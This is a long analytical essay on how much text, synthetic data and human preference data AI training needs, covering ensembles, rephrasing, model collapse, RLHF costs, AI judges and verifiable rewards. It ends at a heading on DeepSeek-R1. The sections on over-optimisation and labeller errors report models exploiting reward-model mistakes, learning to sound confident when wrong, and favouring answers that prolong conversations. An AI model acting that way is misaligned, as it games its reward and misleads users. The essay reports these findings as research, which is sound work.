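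This approach uses a great deal of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, the ensemble took about $1.3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, about 11,000 times the $1.2\times10^{16}$ needed for one compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, training on 100 trillion distinct tokens would take $3\times10^{31}$ FLOP. If budgets level off in 2028 and compute then grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, runs would reach that size around 2047. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the baseline also used far more compute than one compute-optimal pass and the team was not trying to save compute. But it suggests that labs will get only part of the benefit for most of the next two decades.

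A single model that takes less compute to run can keep most of the ensemble's advantage. The team generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage.

The gains were larger in a test on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, made by continuing to train an existing model on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, while the standard method averaged 39.2% with 73 billion. But ensembling accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement over the standard method when both used 4 billion tokens. Most of the rest came from smaller batches, which suggests that the standard settings were poor for so little data.

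*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added another technique, in which the model is also trained to predict the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much text. The paper also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, as ordinary models do. Most of the advantage that earlier studies had reported for diffusion models when text is scarce came from comparing them with badly tuned ordinary models. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88, but with stronger weight decay for both, the ordinary model did slightly better, at 3.42 against 3.48.

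Xu and colleagues also found that having less text hurts larger models more, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't allow for. The estimate of the gains from undertraining relies on that formula, so it is probably somewhat too high.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims the largest data saving so far. It reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matches a standard model trained on a billion tokens. But this tenfold saving is the company's own figure and comes from the smallest dataset of the studies discussed here.

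### Rephrased and invented text

Developers can train a model on ten versions of a page instead of repeating the same page ten times. The simplest way to produce these versions is to have a language model rephrase the page, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. A model can also write new documents, such as textbook chapters, from little more than a topic.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared rephrased web text, invented textbooks and ordinary web text in over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Used alone, rephrased text was no better than web text, and invented textbooks were clearly worse. The best share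 of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports a similar speed-up. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained partly on DatologyAI's rephrased text, needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy that a standard web dataset gave after 180 billion. That is 7.7 times faster, but DatologyAI sells data curation and chose a weak baseline. It rephrased pages from a carefully selected source, while the web dataset was minimally curated. Compared with the best competing synthetic dataset, the speed-up was 2.7 times. Kang and colleagues also compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, so some of their gain may come from cleaning up bad pages.

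These speed-ups count all training tokens, so they measure saved compute. To measure how much human text a method saves, researchers have to give every method the same human text without limiting compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes a suitable unit, the amount of distinct human text that would give the same result in a single pass.

The Stanford group ran a similar test in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026). They again started from 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each document up to 32 times. This worked as well as having 1.48 times as much human text, and further versions would probably have added little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64. A third method, in which the model wrote short explanations of how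 each part of a document leads to the next, gave 1.80.

For every original token, the 32 versions added about 18 new tokens, which together were worth only about half a token of human text. Generating the versions takes little compute compared with training a large model on them. An 8-billion-parameter model could rephrase 100 trillion tokens 32 times using about $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4.

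The source of the benefit is less clear. The model that did the rephrasing had itself trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so it may have added knowledge from that training. Researchers call this distillation. It is very useful to a lab that is catching up, but a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. If distillation explained most of the gain, larger rephrasing models should give better results. Kang and colleagues found no reliable benefit beyond about 8 billion parameters, however, and DatologyAI saw little beyond 3 billion. DatologyAI also found that plain summaries of web pages worked as well as a well-known set of textbooks and stories generated by a larger model. So some of the benefit probably comes from clearer and denser text. This is encouraging for frontier labs, although the Stanford group was more worried about distillation in its third method, which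 gave the best result.

Filtering can add information that the generating model lacked. If a model writes ten solutions to a problem and an automatic check rejects the eight wrong ones, the remaining two are better than the model's average work. Essays and historical accounts usually have no such check, so a second model has to judge their quality, and it makes errors of its own. This may be why Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as maths and code.

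Rephrasing might help most with the web text that filters now discard, and could enlarge the stock several times over if it worked on most of that text. DatologyAI's paper describes one such approach, REWIRE, which rewrites mediocre documents into better ones. But DatologyAI got better results from rephrasing good pages than poor ones, and a rewritten page can't supply facts that the original lacked.

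### How much synthetic text developers use

DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. The full training mix contained 20 trillion tokens, of which 17 trillion were used to train the model. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about 40%, a little above the share that Kang and colleagues found best.

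Other developers disclose less. The Korean company SKT trained A.X K2 on 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic reasoning and agent data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the newest synthetic data came from stronger open models as well as SKT's own, so at least part of it is distillation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 10.6 trillion tokens and reports that synthetic code complements real code, particularly for smaller mixture-of-experts models.

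A few developers have stopped using ordinary web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus meant to cover pretraining and later training in a single stage. A 600-million-parameter model trained on synthetic data was better at calling software tools than a Google model trained on 6 trillion tokens, but the Google model was less than half as large. Tool use is also a narrow skill with a fixed format, so the result is better evidence that synthetic data can teach small models a particular job than that it can replace web text.

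### When models train on their own output

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that training on synthetic text can degrade language models, an effect they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Successive models first lost rare words and facts and eventually produced repetitive nonsense.

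A bell curve shows the mechanism. Suppose someone fits a curve to $n$ measurements, draws $n$ new values from it, and fits the next curve to those. A sample tends to miss the extremes, so the standard fit makes the curve slightly too narrow. On average, the variance shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$ each time, and after $t$ rounds it has fallen to

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

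The curve gets ever narrower, and since no round goes back to the original measurements, nothing restores the lost extremes.

But a lab has no reason to delete its human text after each round. When Shumailov's team kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding new data to it. In a simple regression model, replacement makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the synthetic data from round $i$ make up only about $1/i$ of the total, so each round adds an error proportional to $1/i^2$. The total extra error therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the error of the first round. In their experiments, language models trained on accumulated data also avoided collapse.

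Kim and colleagues object that the comparison wasn't fair, because the accumulating dataset grew every round and took more compute. Their own experiment is stronger evidence. They had a 300-million-parameter model write text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model outperformed the first. The generated text contained no new information about the world, but it could still help because one training run extracts only part of what is in a text, and a second model that starts from different random values can learn some of the rest. The effect is similar to that of a small ensemble.

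Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for labs that replace human text with synthetic text, and archives such as Common Crawl will preserve the older web. However, the evidence covers few generations of models. The large experiments by Kang and colleagues had only one round of training on synthetic text. Rephrased text caused no degradation, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. Developers are already past the first round, as models trained partly on synthetic text generate the training data for the next ones.

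### Whether algorithmic progress saves text

Better algorithms could make a text shortage matter less, even if nobody designs them for that purpose. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite estimates of 3 to 6 times a year for various tasks.

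These estimates of algorithmic progress include anything that reduces the compute needed, including better data. DatologyAI changed only the text, and its 7.7-fold speed-up would count as almost two years of algorithmic progress at a rate of 3 times a year. If part of the past gain came from cleaning up web text, that part will be hard to repeat, because a lab can remove the junk only once.

The figures also combine advances with opposite effects on the demand for text. Suppose a new method makes every token as useful as $g$ tokens were before. A model of the same size then reaches the same loss with $1/g$ of the text and $1/g$ of the compute. Another advance, such as cheaper arithmetic, might cut the compute by the same factor without saving any text. Both would count as the same amount of algorithmic progress. But with the best split between model size and data, the demand for text grows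 as

$$D \propto \sqrt{C/g} \quad\text{if the advance saves data, and}\quad D \propto \sqrt{C\,g} \quad\text{if it only saves compute.}$$

If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, demand for text grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year in the first case and 3.9 in the second, compared with 2.2 without algorithmic progress. Text might last into the late 2030s in the first case, but in the second it would run short sooner than forecast.

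Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has saved data, and that data will therefore not become a bottleneck. It's hard to be sure of this from past models because developers enlarged their models and datasets together, so few cases separate the two effects. If progress had mostly saved data, the best number of tokens per parameter should also have fallen a good deal, but developers have raised the number they use, at least partly because they overtrain. Learning faster from fresh text is also different from getting more out of a fifth pass over the same text, and most of the progress on record comes from a time when fresh text was plentiful.

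### Models and people

People are proof that much greater sample efficiency is possible. Sevilla estimates that a child hears 140 million words before adulthood, which is about 190 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on roughly 180,000 times as many.

The Stanford experiments happen to use 200 million tokens, almost exactly a childhood's worth of text. With that much text, the standard method produces a model about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between 43 equally likely tokens. The extrapolated limit for the best method is 24. The standard method would need about a billion tokens to match that limit, so the improvement covers very little of the distance to V4-Pro. If the tenfold saving that Q Labs claims held at every scale, it would still leave an 18,000-fold gap.

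The comparison is unfair to models in some ways. V4-Pro has learned many languages, facts from several professions and a great deal of code, while the child has learned one or two languages and how to live with other people. Children can also ask questions and experiment, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. Nobody knows how much of the gap these differences explain, so the comparison is a poor basis for predicting how much text future models will need, though it does show that today's requirements are not fixed.

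### How far the evidence reaches

| Method | Worth this multiple of the text | Distinct text in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition (already in the 300 trillion) | 3 to 5.5 | Up to 88 billion tokens |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.1 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, five models | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Hidden-token practice, added to weight decay | About 1.3 | 200 to 400 million tokens |
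| Rephrasing and added explanations | 1.5 to 1.8 | 200 million tokens |
| Q Labs' ensemble | 10, by its own account | 100 million tokens |

Experiments have shown a gain of about two to four times beyond repetition. The gains from using an ensemble of five models, hiding tokens and adding explanations can't simply be multiplied, which would give almost nine times, because all three reduce overfitting and their effects partly overlap. Kim and colleagues did find that synthetic documents and ensembles work well together, whereas text from a model of the same size added nothing to an ensemble.

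A fourfold larger stock of text supports a compute-optimal run with 16 times the compute. Compute would grow that much in less than two years if it increased fivefold a year, but would take about eight years at 1.4 times a year. Text would take longer still to become the limit if much of the compute went into ensembles.

These methods will stretch the text stock only as far as their gains hold at larger scale. The Stanford group repeated its 2025 experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found about the same advantage. Its fitted curves suggest that the advantage will persist, but the stock of good web text is some 60,000 times larger than the largest of these datasets. At the scale of trillions of tokens, the public evidence consists of finished models such as Trinity Large, with no comparison model trained on the same human text without the synthetic part.

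## Training on human preferences: how many judgements it takes and what they cost

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Someone has to request these judgements, whereas people wrote most of the web's text for their own purposes. Developers use preference data to teach models qualities that no automatic check can score, such as whether an explanation is clear. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

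### From a comparison to a trained model

For each prompt, a person picks the better of two model answers or ranks a longer list. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), people are often better at choosing between answers than at writing good ones, so comparisons are more practical to collect than demonstrations.

The reward model stands in for these people, because reinforcement learning needs far more scores than they could give by hand. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. If answers A and B get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers A:

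$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose someone asks why a boiler keeps losing pressure, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the labeller picks A, the error is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks B, the error is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pushes the scores closer together, 2.7 times as strongly. Only the difference between the scores matters, so labellers don't have to rate answers on an absolute scale.

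The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the model receives

$$r(x,y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training and $\pi_0$ its probability under the original. If training has made an answer ten times likelier than it was, the penalty is $2.3\lambda$. The developer chooses $\lambda$. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that people actually compared, because the reward model's predictions are most reliable there.

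### The early experiments

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of clips one to two seconds long and pick the better one. Each judgement took three to five seconds. After 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill for which nobody had written a score.

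The comparisons and the computing were both cheap. In a footnote, the team estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about \$36 at the American minimum wage, and that the compute for one Atari run cost about \$25.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team collected them all at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early play and learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Preference data can therefore go out of date as a model improves and produces answers unlike the ones people judged, and the developer then needs new comparisons.

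OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for part of a set of 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent. The reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

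Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Fine-tuning the larger InstructGPT model, first on demonstrations and then with the reward model, took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

Labellers preferred the small model because they were judging how well each model did what OpenAI's customers had asked, and GPT-3 had only been trained to continue documents. Their preference doesn't mean that the small model contained more knowledge. But for doing what customers asked, human feedback was the limiting input in 2022, since a few tens of thousands of rankings helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

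### Why a shortage of judgements differs from a shortage of text

A typical preference dataset has 100,000 to 500,000 pairs of answers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so the human judgements in 500,000 pairs would fit into about 63 kilobytes. If each pair, including the prompt, came to 1,000 tokens, the whole dataset would have half a billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 66,000 times as many.

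No developer could afford to pay people to write pretraining text in the same way. At one cent a word, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would cost about \$250 billion. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* argues that the people who produced such text should receive more than developers spend on any other part of a model. Developers get most of it for nothing, which lets them use so much but also means it can run out.

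There is no fixed stock of preference data to use up. A developer who needs more can pay people to judge for more hours, and next year the same people can judge the next model's answers. More chips don't help directly, since they let a model write more answers but don't make people read faster. Redwood Research compares bought data to compute, because a company can keep accumulating such data by spending money, whereas better algorithms depend on a small number of ideas. This analogy fits preference data only partly, since old judgements lose value as models change.

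### How many comparisons a million dollars buys

Prices vary widely with the difficulty of the judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a human-labelled pair at 10 to 70 cents and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Skywork AI employed fewer than 20 annotators for its reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives \$2 to \$5 per comparison when three annotators judge each pair, and about a tenth of that for an AI judge, but cites no source for these prices.

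Experts cost more. The San Francisco company Mercor, which hires professionals to train AI models, pays up to \$100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. The table assumes each comparison takes 5 minutes for a short answer and 30 minutes for something like a contract or a long calculation.

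| Who judges | Price per comparison | Comparisons for \$1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors watching short clips, 2017 | \$0.007 | 139 million |
| Skywork's annotators | \$0.10 to \$0.70 | 1.4 to 10 million |
| An AI judge | \$0.20 to \$0.50 | 2 to 5 million |
| Three annotators per pair | \$2 to \$5 | 200,000 to 500,000 |
| An expert, 5 minutes | \$8.33 | 120,000 |
| An expert, 30 minutes | \$50 | 20,000 |

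A leading lab can easily afford ordinary preference data. At \$2 to \$5 a pair, a typical dataset costs between \$200,000 and \$2.5 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about \$480 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, so even \$2.5 million is only about half a percent of that.

A very large expert dataset would be harder to get. Skywork's published collection has 26 million curated pairs. Labelling all of them by hand would cost \$2.6 to \$18 million at Skywork's own prices. Experts who took 5 minutes on each pair would cost about \$217 million and need 2.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,100 people. Skywork had AI models do most of the labelling instead.

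### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it will learn to exploit them. At first the reward model's scores and the real quality of the answers rise together. Later the scores keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true quality, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

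They tried both reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one, using the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ for this distance, the true score followed

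$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The team proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

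Past the peak, using more compute to optimise against the same reward model makes the answers worse. This limit is stricter than the limit on text data, where a larger model trained on the same data usually still improves a little. A drift penalty didn't raise the peak in these experiments. It worked much like stopping the training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on the settings it used.

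Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, all of them improved, and larger ones generally improved faster, so a developer can partly make up for having fewer comparisons by using a bigger reward model. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one, while four times as many comparisons gave much better results. Web text, in contrast, keeps most of its value on the second pass.

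### Diminishing returns from more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much further comparisons add. They increased the number from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, and recorded the best true score that each resulting reward model could deliver. The gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\ln M},$$

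where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 10%. At \$2 to \$5 each, the extra 900,000 would cost \$1.8 to \$4.5 million.

Their explanation is that training on preferences resembles picking the best item from a random pile. The more items people have compared, the better the best one is likely to be, but if quality follows a bell curve, the best item improves very slowly as the pile grows. The theory also implies that the permitted KL divergence, which measures how far the model drifts during training, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who buys ten times as many comparisons can therefore train only slightly harder against the reward model.

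The exact curve is uncertain, because plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well in most tests. By that formula, the same tenfold increase would add 20%. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. No people took part, the reward models had at most 4 billion parameters, and all the answers came from one unchanging model. A lab that keeps collecting comparisons on its newest model's answers might do better, as Christiano and colleagues' experience with Pong suggests.

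Labs therefore have more reason to buy new kinds of comparisons than to buy more of the same. Suppose a lab wanted reward models to cover 1,000 occupations, and each occupation needed 2,000 comparisons, the number at which learning began in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. At the expert prices above, the 2 million comparisons would cost between \$17 million and \$100 million. The cost could be lower, since related occupations would probably share some of the data, or higher, since 2,000 comparisons is only where improvement starts.

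### Disagreement, and answers that people cannot check

Labellers often disagree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each pair of answers had one correct choice and labellers made independent mistakes at the same rate, a single labeller would be right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most of the comparisons for InstructGPT.

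Some developers discard pairs on which annotators disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends dropping pairs with less than 70% agreement. If three annotators judge each pair, only unanimous pairs remain. At InstructGPT's rate of agreement, the lab would then discard about 41% of the comparisons it had paid for. It would also lose many of the close cases, from which a reward model might learn the most.

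Random mistakes are manageable because they tend to cancel out. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the judge's real preference, and found the same slow growth. But disagreement can also reflect real differences in what people want. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the team wrote that it had tuned the model to their preferences and its own instructions, not to human values in general. Its reward models predicted the choices of labellers they hadn't learned from almost as accurately as those of labellers they had (69.6% against 72.4%), but all of the labellers had passed the same screening test.

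Errors that most people share are worse, since more labels don't remove them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than the correct one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to sound confident.

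InstructGPT seems to have learned the opposite habit, hedging too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. In both cases, the model learns what labellers reward, whether or not that improves its answers.

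Checking answers properly takes time and often expertise. Skywork's protocol required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but the annotators made the final judgement. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip answers they weren't qualified to judge. That avoids bad labels, but it leaves the reward model with few examples in the subjects where users most need a reliable answer. For those subjects, the lab has to find a human expert or a non-human judge.

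### AI judges in place of people

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to a short list of written principles. The model's choices replaced human labels about harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels about helpfulness. Training on such machine judgements, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), uses compute in place of some human time.

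How well AI judges match people depends on the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the agreement at 85 to 90%, but Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched real human preferences only 67.7% of the time. Part of the difference may come from dropping pairs that people disagree on, which leaves the easier ones. The lower figure is not far below the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other, about 73%, although they judged different questions.

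AI judges do worse when the answers are hard to check. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to difficult test questions, such as programming problems, GPT-4o picked the right answer 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o is from 2024, and current models are surely better judges. But they also write answers that are harder to check, so the judges have to keep improving.

Skywork's work shows that a small amount of human labelling can support a much larger set of preference pairs. The team started with a seed set of existing pairs, part of which people checked carefully, then trained a reward model and tested it against the human labels. Where the model failed, the software looked for similar unlabelled pairs and passed them to several AI models, along with human-labelled examples of the same kind. The AI models voted on each pair. The cycle ran eight times, until the collection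 had about a million pairs. The software then sorted through tens of millions more without human labelling.

One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, against 70.4% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Its lead was smaller on the benchmark of human preferences, at 70.6% against 67.7%. When the team removed parts of the pipeline, it found that both the human labels and the human examples shown to the AI judges mattered. The team also drew its raw material from more than 40 public datasets, so the method reused a good deal of earlier labelling, some of it human.

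Other developers build their datasets without annotators. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for example, describes an RLHF dataset of 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference answer. Some of the prompts still came from users of chat services, and the team hired people to rank answers to test how well its reward model matched human preferences. With AI judges, people label far fewer pairs, but someone still has to write the principles and check whether the judge is right. An AI judge can also share the blind spots of the model it is judging, especially if both learned from the same text.

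### The move to experts

Labs' spending on human data has grown quickly since 2024. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, had revenue of about \$870 million in 2024 and expected \$2 billion in 2025. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, estimates that spending across all data vendors is roughly \$7 billion a year and could grow more than tenfold by 2030. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, the chief executive of the data vendor Labelbox claims that every Western frontier lab spends over \$1 billion a year on training data. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is consistent with willdepue's estimate.

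Whether human data cost more than compute depends on which compute you count. A billion dollars a year for human data is about twice what OpenAI is thought to have spent on its final training runs in 2024, but far less than a lab's total compute bill, which for Anthropic reached nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Much of the spending on human feedback no longer goes to simple comparisons. Forethought notes that companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts, who write demonstrations and build training environments. This is probably partly because extra comparisons bring only slow gains, and partly because models now give answers that an untrained person cannot assess.

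Mercor is the best-documented example. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at \$614 million, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of AI models. Mercor pays around two thirds of its revenue, or about \$2.3 million a day, to contractors, including lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates. In February, Minfin put the daily figure at over \$1.5 million.

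Investors expect the growth to continue. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He runs Mercor, which in November raised \$750 million at a valuation of \$20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. The company also plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

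AI is taking over part of the work even there. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, which presumably exclude payments to contractors. Mercor has also agreed to buy a company that designs RL environments, which some researchers expect to replace part of human feedback.

There are enough qualified people for much more of this work. If all vendors pay two thirds of their revenue to workers, \$7 billion a year covers about 47 million hours at \$100 each. That is full-time work for some 23,000 people, or twice as many at \$50 an hour. A tenfold increase would take several hundred thousand people, a small part of the world's professionals. Shortages are more likely in narrow specialities, where only a few hundred people can judge an answer and most of them prefer other work.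 Higher pay will attract some of them, but new specialists can't be trained quickly.

### Feedback from the people who use the models

Users of AI products provide judgements for free. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, attracts 5 million people a month, according to Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. They come partly to try unreleased models, and Arena sells the resulting rankings and analysis to the labs. If each visitor made only one comparison a month, the site would collect 60 million a year, more than the 40 million pairs that Skywork started with. A lab with its own popular chatbot can also ask its users to compare answers.

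The supply of user votes grows with the number of users and costs the lab very little, so labs are unlikely to run short of preferences about everyday answers. These votes are a good measure of what people like, but users rarely check an answer before choosing it and few are experts in what they ask about, so the votes are a much weaker measure of what is correct.

Labs can also learn from what users do, such as whether they keep an answer or ask for another. These signals are even more plentiful, but they may reflect a company's goals more than the user's. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. A reward model trained on time spent would give higher scores to answers that prolong the conversation, even when the user only wanted a quick one.

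## Training on answers a machine can check

When software can check whether an answer is right, a developer can score millions of attempts without asking people to judge them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards therefore lets a lab turn compute into training data, but only for tasks where software can check the answers.

### One problem, step by step

Suppose a training set contains this question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are multiples of 3 or of 5, but not of both? The stored answer is 401. The model writes 16 attempts, each with some reasoning and a final number. Four arrive at 401. Nine arrive at 467 because they include the 66 multiples of 15, and three make other mistakes. A short program compares each final number with 401 and gives the attempt a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't.

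Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek uses, then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s$ its standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The program looks only at the final number, so an attempt that reached 401 through two errors that cancel out earns as much as a sound one. Over thousands of problems, though, careful habits such as rereading the question produce right answers more often than luck does, so they become more common.

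The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, so tasks have to suit its current level. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks, and several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 28% in a group of 16 attempts and 73% in a group of 64. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks go out of date as the model improves, much as preference data do.

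### The case of DeepSeek-R1

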